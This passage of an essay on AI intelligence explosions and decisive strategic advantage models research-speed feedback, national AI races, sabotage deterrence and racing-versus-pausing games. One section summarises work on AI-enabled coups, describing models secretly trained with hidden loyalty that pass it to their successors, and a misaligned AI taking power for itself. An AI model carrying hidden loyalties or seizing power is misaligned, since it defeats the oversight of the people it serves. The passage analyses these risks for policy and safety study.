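To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AIs do the research, they also work twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing by two gives the time that a doubling takes compared with the last one:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a month.

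| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 months |
| 1 | the same | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Twelve doublings a year |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 | The fourth doubling ends after 15 months |

Progress explodes if *r* is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1. Whether *r* exceeds 1 is the question about returns on reinvestment that Yudkowsky left open in 2013, now stated so that it can be studied with data. A fixed set of chips has physical limits, so the software running on it can't improve forever and *r* must eventually fall. Nobody knows how far above human level AI would be when that happened.

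Progress could still be fast even if it fizzled. At an *r* of 0.7, with a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculated that software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They thought this was roughly the pace of AI progress from all causes at the time, but it would happen when AI could already replace its own researchers.

### What the data say about *r*

For image recognition, the research group Epoch estimated *r* at 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. All the central estimates except the one for chess are above 1, but several of the fields have little to do with language models.

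Epoch measured research effort in image recognition by counting the people who published papers on it, so a student's first paper and a major laboratory's best work count as the same kind of input. The efficiency figures also mostly measure the efficiency of training a system, but the loop depends on how efficiently the company can run its automated researchers.

Eth and Davidson thought the true value was higher, because these figures leave out better ways of using a trained model and entirely new abilities. They allowed up to a doubling of *r* for each, and reached a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then halved it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and automated ones in this scenario would not. Whether an explosion occurs depends on these adjustments. For example, halving Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition to account for fixed hardware, and adding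 nothing for unmeasured gains, gives an *r* of 0.7, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

The halving itself is disputed. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a million automated researchers with the same chips can't run a million times as many experiments. Some algorithms may also be useful only at scales nobody has tried. If so, past researchers were making the easy discoveries at each new scale, and those would run out on a fixed stock of chips.

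Eth and Davidson answered that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Small experiments help less if the most important questions are about the newest and largest systems. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle whether researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. Researchers could do so in one version of the analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the models that experiments have to test. The data evidently covered too few companies and years to give a clear answer.

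Training time is a separate obstacle, because a new model may take months to train, however good its design. Eth and Davidson thought this would delay an explosion more than prevent one, if developers used some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the limit is 20 months. But developers can't use the same efficiency gains both to shorten training and to improve their models.

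They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30% and 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed when AI takes over the research and that people don't intervene. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden also considered the size of the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, but only about 20% likely that more than ten would.

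### What happens to a one-month lead

The same equations show how *r* affects a lead. Suppose two companies have equal hardware and follow the same path, but one automates its research a month before the other. The table gives the leader's software level as a multiple of its rival's.

| Months since the leader automated its research | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
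| 2 | 2.9 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3.3 | 95 | 2 | 1.3 |

A one-month lead becomes enormous within a few weeks if *r* is 2, and nearly disappears if *r* is 0.5. Developers today are often several months apart, so an ordinary lead could matter a great deal if *r* were well above 1.

An advantage in hardware can matter more than a head start. If two companies automate their research on the same day but one has half as many chips, that company takes twice as long to make the same progress. After 3.3 months at an *r* of 2, the better-equipped company's software is about 240 times as good as its rival's. A project that wanted a decisive advantage would therefore have reason to buy more chips as well as to automate its research early.

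But if the leader and its rival are following the same path, the lead is temporary. Once the leader's software approaches its limits, the rival reaches the same level a month later. The leader has about that long to do something whose effects outlast its lead, such as sabotaging the rival or buying up the rival's chips. The rival may also steal the leader's software, which would close the gap sooner. A brief lead can still be dangerous, but the leader needs a plan for using it and the means to carry it out very quickly.

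### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought, the research organisation that published the work on *r*, considered whether a country could use a lead to dominate the world without an attack, simply by growing. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth may then speed up as an economy gets bigger, so that a larger economy pulls away from a smaller one.

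In the simplest version, output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the pace. Take a country with 60% of world output, a rival bloc with 40%, and a *k* at which the larger economy's output would become infinite after 30 years. After 20 years the larger economy has 71% of the total, and after 29 years it has 94%.

This works only for whoever starts with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely with each other. Forethought suggested that a lead in AI might raise the American share above half, noting that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. But Britain started from a small share, and a country that already has a quarter can't multiply its share by eight. The United States and its allies already produce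 more than half.

A country that stopped trading would also lose access to machines and materials it can't make for itself. Forethought thought this loss would be worth it for a country that wanted dominance, because the economy would soon recover if output doubled every year or every few weeks. Imitation is a harder problem, since other countries can copy what the leader invents, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. American companies would want to sell their AI's services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach a German factory to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, unpopular government effort that made everyone, including Americans, poorer in the short run.

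In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader replied that spying and leaks would nearly stop once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The reader thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument is stronger on theft than on trade, because a country that keeps its research secret can still reveal a great deal through the products it sells, and if it sells nothing, it gives up the gains that would have helped it grow.

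Forethought also pointed out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with a temporary lead might claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, and so keep its advantage after others matched its technology. That would solve the problem of the one-month lead, but only if the country could get its machines into space and defend its claims before rivals followed.

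A single company would find this much harder. In Forethought's example, it acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its stock every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Forethought at first expected such equipment to double about once a year when AI reached human level, though it later thought faster growth more plausible after a software explosion. The company would also need its own government not to intervene.

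### A small group inside the state

Few governments could make their people accept years of trade restrictions for the sake of dominance far in the future. A small group that had seized power might be able to, and Forethought gave this as one way the outgrowth scenario could happen. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examined how such a group might seize power.

Anyone who seizes a country has always needed many other people to help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and either may warn the public. If AIs can do these jobs, a leader no longer needs that consent. Davidson and his co-authors described three ways this could happen:

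- **Open loyalty to one person.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AIs that follow his orders, including illegal ones.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and the government eventually puts such systems into its army.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control the best systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons while everyone else has much weaker ones.

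A software explosion matters most when access to the resulting systems is exclusive. If a company's systems improve a hundredfold in a few months and only a handful of executives or officials can use the newest ones, those people may gain more power over their colleagues and their government than any rival company could.

A group needs a much smaller advantage to stage a coup than to dominate the world. It has to overcome its own country's institutions, and it can use the country's own weapons to do so, even if its software is no better than a foreign rival's. After the coup it would rule one country, and other nuclear powers would remain. It would have a decisive strategic advantage only if that country already had one or could go on to gain one.

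The obvious safeguards are to train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. These depend on someone being able to check what a company does internally, and a very fast takeoff would leave little time for that. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* added that the plotters might not keep the power they seized. They would have to trust their AIs to seize it and couldn't easily have people supervise them, so a misaligned AI could take the power for itself. On this view, the plotters would be removing safeguards that also protected them.

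### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026, the companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI did. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company found no sustained doubling of progress.

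These two findings are compatible. In Davidson's 2023 model, automating a share *x* of research tasks multiplies the speed of progress by at least 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the rest. His best guess for the upper limit, with unlimited AI workers, was the cube of that figure. For 26% of tasks, the range is 1.35 to about 2.5 times. Leading work under supervision is less than automating it, so the real effect would probably be nearer the low end.

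Partial automation also weakens the feedback. Suppose for simplicity that people and chips stay fixed and that research effort grows as *S*^*a*, where *a* is the share of the work that AI does. Progress then accelerates only if *a* × *r* exceeds 1. If *r* is 2, AI must do more than half of the work. If AI does 26%, *r* must be above 3.8, near the top of even Eth and Davidson's more generous range. The rise from less than 1% to 26% could therefore have little visible effect, while one more doubling, to 52%, could start an explosion if *r* is 2.

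OpenAI announced earlier the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people directed it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

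Defining the problem and judging the answer may be the hardest parts of research to automate. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models have appeared since. Unlike the companies' figures, however, these findings come from outsiders, who had people familiar with the problems judge the work.

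Anthropic and OpenAI made their announcements within two weeks of each other. The figures measure different things, so they don't show which company is ahead, but both companies seem to be automating research. If both continue, the first to automate all of it may lead by a few months or less. With an *r* below 1, the second company would then nearly catch up. With an *r* of 2, the first could go through the whole explosion in a few months, before the second began.

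## Decisive advantage as an argument about states, 2017 to 2025

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about a decisive advantage mainly as a danger. Between 2017 and 2025, American executives, commentators and officials used the same idea to argue that the United States should build the most advanced AI before China did. In 1966, Cade had already described nations competing for such an advantage, but the people making the argument now had influence in Washington.

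### Falling behind China

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began to speak of a race, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

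These were warnings about an ordinary competition, in which a country that falls behind loses sales and military strength but can still catch up. They didn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, used similar reasoning to call for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in Washington policy circles took up the ideas that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would have a decisive strategic advantage. If all three were true, slowing China down was urgent.

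The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the new popularity of these ideas can't explain the first controls. But some of the people behind the controls may have already known the ideas. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

Companies that wanted contracts or lighter regulation had a motive to promote the race. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and another research centre that helped to shape the administration's thinking.

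### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI much more intelligent than people, made the fullest case in "Situational Awareness", a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He thought that AI able to do the work of a human researcher could arrive by 2027. Perhaps a hundred million copies of it would then automate AI research, make a decade's progress in a year, and produce superintelligence. Billions of superintelligent scientists and engineers would work on weapons, among other things, and make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

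Aschenbrenner's main evidence that such progress would be decisive was the Gulf War of 1991, which he discussed in *The Free World Must Prevail*. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If progress ran ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years would produce the same gap. He thought a lead of about this length would bring "complete dominance", and that even a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

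This argument closely resembles Kokotajlo's 2019 claim that a three-year lead could be worth 30 years, and it has the same weakness. The coalition had also had decades to manufacture its weapons and train people to use them. Aschenbrenner answered that robots would build factories and that the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. But if the leader's economy grew by 30% a year and its rival's by 3%, its size relative to the rival's would increase only about 1.6-fold in two years. A tenfold increase would take a decade, long after a two-year lead had run out. Most of the advantage would therefore have to come from better weapons, not more of them, and the leader would still have to produce enough of the new weapons to matter.

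Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome these too. Better sensors could find submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He pointed to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which defenders reportedly stopped 99%. If the 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the same success rate would have let three through. The leader would need a much better defence, and would have to trust it without having tested it in a nuclear war.

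Even the victory over Iraq didn't give the coalition control of the country. Saddam Hussein was still in power when the coalition stopped fighting, and he ruled for another twelve years. Aschenbrenner at least explains how a lead in AI could become military superiority, which many people who discuss the race leave out. He also concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

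### A lead that China could steal

Aschenbrenner didn't think the United States would keep its lead by default. He thought China could already make adequate AI chips, though at two or three times the cost for the same performance, and could build power stations much faster than the United States. American companies had better algorithms, which might soon be worth as much as ten or even a hundred times more computing power. But a spy could pass on the most important ideas in a one-hour call, or steal a finished model. So he wanted the companies to tighten their security immediately, and he doubted any private company could keep out Chinese intelligence by itself.

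This was one of his main reasons for expecting a government programme, which he called "The Project". In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts under government direction, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the government to respond as it had to Covid, when Congress went from doing little to spending more than a tenth of national income. The Manhattan Project had also started slowly. Officials at first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began more than two years after Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt.

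Aschenbrenner said his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also recommended the programme, calling it the only sane option. He thought private control of superintelligence would be worse, because the head of a company might be able to overthrow the government. The state, he argued, at least had courts, a constitution and generals who would refuse illegal orders.

But elsewhere in the essays he warned that a dictator's robot army would be perfectly obedient. An American one might be just as obedient, and then the generals' refusal would matter much less. He wanted Congress involved and suggested that the Senate confirm the programme's leaders, but he left most of the design of such checks to others.

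### The commission's Manhattan Project

Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first of 32 recommendations in its annual report of 19 November 2024, as quoted by MeriTalk, was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission defined this as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

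The recommendation doesn't explain how having such a system first would let the United States dominate China. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued from history that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Britain did this with steam power, for example, but shifting the balance of power is much less than domination. The Obsolete Newsletter criticised the commission for calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

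The report called the United States and China "neck and neck" and said the leader varied by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. If this were true of the most advanced AI, the United States would be in the situation Aschenbrenner considered most dangerous, a close race in which neither side can slow down without risking falling behind.

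The Manhattan Project is a warning about judging a rival's progress. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the Americans continued the project.

### Amodei's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead. The democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to countries that supported them. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than fighting. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

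Amodei said little in that essay about how AI would produce military superiority or why a temporary lead would last. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones on some tasks, he gave a reason why a lead might last. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI might help to build better AI, so a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presented this as a possibility, not a prediction. Whether it is likely depends on the returns to automated research and how quickly rivals could copy the results.

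Amodei thought the outcome would depend mostly on chips. He estimated that DeepSeek's model was close to American models seven to ten months older, and guessed that better methods made training about four times cheaper each year. On those figures, a company ten months behind in methods needs about three times as much computing power to get the same result. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, and Amodei expected AI smarter than nearly everyone to require millions. A country with 50,000 chips would have a twentieth as many as a rival with one million, so the gap in hardware could matter much more than the gap in methods.

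He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, and the world would be unipolar for at least a while. Otherwise it would be bipolar. He didn't expect a bipolar world to stay balanced, because even with equally good AI, China might use its larger industrial base and its ability to direct more talent and money to military uses to take a commanding lead. By the same reasoning, a lead in AI wouldn't be enough for the United States if it couldn't build the weapons its AI designed.

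Amodei didn't expect China's own chips to compete with American designs any time soon, but Aschenbrenner thought they would be good enough if China made enough of them. If Aschenbrenner was right, export controls would only delay China. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competed with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in the controls.

### Wonder weapons and world markets

RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, was more cautious. In "AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems" (February 2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five things that advanced AI might do:

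- give its first owner a decisive "wonder weapon"
- gradually change what makes countries powerful
- help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction
- act on goals of its own
- make the world less stable, even if nobody wins.

Mitre and Predd didn't claim to know which of these problems would arise, and wanted the government to prepare for all of them. A crash programme to build AI first might help with the first problem but make the last two worse. They also argued that, nuclear weapons aside, how well an institution adopts a technology has usually mattered more than who invented it. The Gulf War partly supports this argument, since the coalition's crews had trained for years with equipment that Iraq's army couldn't have learned to use in a few months.

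The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". In the passage that TRT World quotes, it claims that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. "Dominance" here mostly means dominating an industry, rather than world domination in Bostrom's sense. The plan aims to export American chips and models, whereas a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have good reason to keep its best systems to itself. China replied with its own plan, which warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

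### A reason to hurry

Aschenbrenner and Amodei made these arguments without Bostrom's term, "decisive strategic advantage". It also doesn't appear in the commission's top recommendation, RAND's list of five problems or the opening of the Action Plan. But a reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes superintelligence as conferring a "decisive strategic advantage", where Aschenbrenner had written of a decisive military advantage. Amadori and colleagues later used the term for the views of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and RAND.

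| Text | Its own wording | Link from AI to domination | Control of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | "decisive military advantage" | Argued at length | Difficult, and a reason to want a long lead |
| Commission's recommendation | "racing to and acquiring" AGI | Assumed | Not discussed |
| Amodei's two essays | "durable advantage" | Argued briefly, as a possibility | Mostly set aside |
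| RAND's five problems | "wonder weapon" | One possibility of several | One of the five problems |
| AI Action Plan | "global dominance" in AI | Claims only broad benefits | A subject for research |

Bostrom argued in his book that the possibility of a decisive advantage made it urgent to learn how to control AI before anyone built it. The commission used a similar possibility as a reason to build the AI sooner, which follows only if its owner can control it. Otherwise, as the physicist Max Tegmark argued, whoever finishes first may be the first to lose control. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he called Amodei's strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests.

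Aschenbrenner accepted that superintelligence might escape control, but argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safer and still be ahead, while a country two months ahead could not. The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports this, because in it a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions when every team knows the others' capabilities. But Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead of a few months might be decisive, and in that case the leader would be under great pressure not to spend six months on safety.

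He considered a treaty unrealistic. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more, but a country that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive lead within months. Instead, he wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. Under the deal, China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

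This is much like Drexler's plan for nanotechnology, in which the weaker side would also have to trust a promise it couldn't enforce. Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives to strike first, before anyone had pulled irreversibly ahead. China would therefore have the most reason to attack just before the offer was due. The deal is harder to reach if the lead would be decisive, as he argues, but there is less reason to race if it wouldn't be.

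Amodei answered that he wanted to stop authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, not to deny their people the benefits of AI. This explains why he wanted democracies to be ahead, but not how they would keep control of what they built or stop their own leaders from misusing it. He paid more attention to both problems in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he called for mandatory tests for loss of control and said governments should have the power to block dangerous models. He also warned that AI could allow "a surprise seizure of power", and that governments might use automated armies to entrench themselves.

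## Deterrence, diffusion and doubts about a winnable race, 2025 to 2026

Aschenbrenner thought a country about to fall permanently behind would have a strong reason to strike first. From 2025 on, several writers took this further and argued that nobody could count on winning the race, because rivals who believed in a decisive advantage wouldn't let the leader finish. Others doubted that the winner would gain such an advantage.

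### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any state trying to get sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They accepted that a state with superintelligence might be able to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons, and concluded that those countries would act before it gained that ability. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China.

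They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. A worried state would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If these failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down.

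Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the commission's idea of a Manhattan Project because rivals would see it as a bid for world control. They also rejected both leaving developers alone and relying on a voluntary moratorium. They feared officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI if the alternative was falling behind.

For the threat of sabotage to prevent a race, four things have to be true:

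- Rivals can tell what the leader is doing.
- They learn of it early enough to respond.
- They can do serious damage to the project.
- The leader believes they would accept the risk of war.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to strengthen these conditions. For example, governments could agree on which projects were too dangerous, allow inspections, and put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

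### What rivals could see and destroy

Hendrycks proposed that no state should cross the line into fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that there may be no clear moment when a developer crosses that line. AI takes over research a little at a time, and a model trained to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research. Anthropic's 2026 figures fit this description, because the share of its research led by Claude rose with no clear point at which a rival should have attacked.

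MIRI also found a circularity in the plan. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a country can tell when its own power grid has failed. It would need spies to find out how much of a foreign company's research was being done by AI, and the company itself might not know exactly.

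Hendrycks and Khoja expected automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. Abecassis thought it might happen too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. In the software equations, if *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, then after two months the leader's software is about six times as good as at the start, and after three months it is nearly 70 times as good. If a rival government spent the third month confirming its intelligence and consulting its allies, the leader's software would improve more than tenfold in that time.

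Whether sabotage would do enough damage is also uncertain. Data centres for the largest models are expensive, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja thought most laboratories had lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Abecassis answered that developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack, and that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, American and Chinese players constantly sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing both sides without stopping either.

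A delay might still be enough to prevent a decisive advantage. If a leader is three months ahead and an attack sets it back six months, its rival takes a three-month lead and has to expect to be attacked itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that this cycle could continue indefinitely, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without enormous data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hoped only that it would last some years, until states could set up a system of verification.

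### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compared the proposal with nuclear deterrence. A government can see nuclear missiles coming, usually knows who fired them, and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive for it to retaliate. It is much less certain about a rival's AI or the effects of a cyberattack. The country ahead in AI could also deter the saboteur. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

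Hendrycks and Khoja thought the comparison misleading because their proposal relies on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliating afterwards. A saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it may not matter whether the victim knows who was responsible. They cited American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. The example shows that a powerful state will sabotage a weaker one, but not that one nuclear power will sabotage another, as the proposal requires.

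The threat of sabotage also depends on whether governments believe superintelligence would be decisive. If Chinese leaders don't, they have little reason to risk a war over it. Wildeford and Delaney thought the United States might then win a decisive advantage because China hadn't understood what was happening. A government that tells the world superintelligence will bring dominance therefore makes an attack on its own data centres more likely.

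MIRI suggested drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of enough computing power to train the most capable models. Other states could see a factory or a huge data centre more easily than a change in how a company does research, and would have more time to act. But countries would also give up or postpone useful AI.

### A smaller prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recalculated what two countries gain from each choice, given the dangers of racing and their doubt that a small lead would be decisive. The table lists their illustrative payoffs to one country, where higher is better.

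| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With greater risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage as well | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the supporters' view, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, a country whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing, so both can hold back. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

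The bottom row depends on an exact tie. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum said that only the order of the payoffs matters, and if racing alone were worth even slightly more than 3, the dilemma would return. Their table shows how much depends on the value of winning, but it doesn't establish what that value is.

They also argued that racing makes AI harder to control. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a country that finds a problem won't stop for fear of falling behind.

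### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked how bad losing control would have to be for two self-interested states to pause. Their model builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, but allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a "Frontrunner" and a "Laggard" each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after pausing is completely safe, but one that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing, which is the closest the model comes to a decisive strategic advantage. In a catastrophe, each side loses *C*.

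If both make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*)),

where *Δ* is its lead in capability and *σ* is the amount of uncertainty. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to the racer's side of the gap.

Take two equally capable states, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. Each has a 50% chance if they make the same choice, but a state that races alone has an 82% chance. Its expected payoff is then

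0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*),

compared with 0.5 if both pause. The table gives the payoffs for three values of *C*.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. For equal states, Preemption changes to Trust when *C* reaches about 1.6, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about 8.9. In Trust, each state would pause if it could be sure the other would too, so inspections and diplomacy could decide the outcome.

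The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when one state is ahead of the other. With a lead of 0.2 and a *C* of 2, the Frontrunner does best to pause whatever its rival does. The Laggard then races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A leader that uses its advantage to be careful, as Aschenbrenner recommended, may therefore tempt its rival to catch up by neglecting safety.

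The model's results also depend on the belief in a decisive advantage. If *W* is 0.5 instead of 1, two equal states can agree to pause once *C* reaches about 0.3, and racing by both states stops being stable once *C* reaches about 3.9. Doubts about a decisive advantage therefore make restraint possible even for governments that worry less about catastrophe.

But in the equations, one state still builds superintelligence and wins after both have "paused", and it does so with no risk. The calculation therefore compares reckless development with perfectly safe development. Under a real moratorium, neither state would get the prize, and both would have to keep monitoring each other.

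Roussel and colleagues thought governments were coming to see loss of control as more damaging, and cited the open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. These show that concern was spreading, but a government can fund an institute without being willing to give up a lead. Leaders may also disagree about *C*, so one could see a reason to pause while the other saw a reason to race.

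### Losing, fighting or losing control

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that starts a race may lose it, start a war, or lose control of its own AI.

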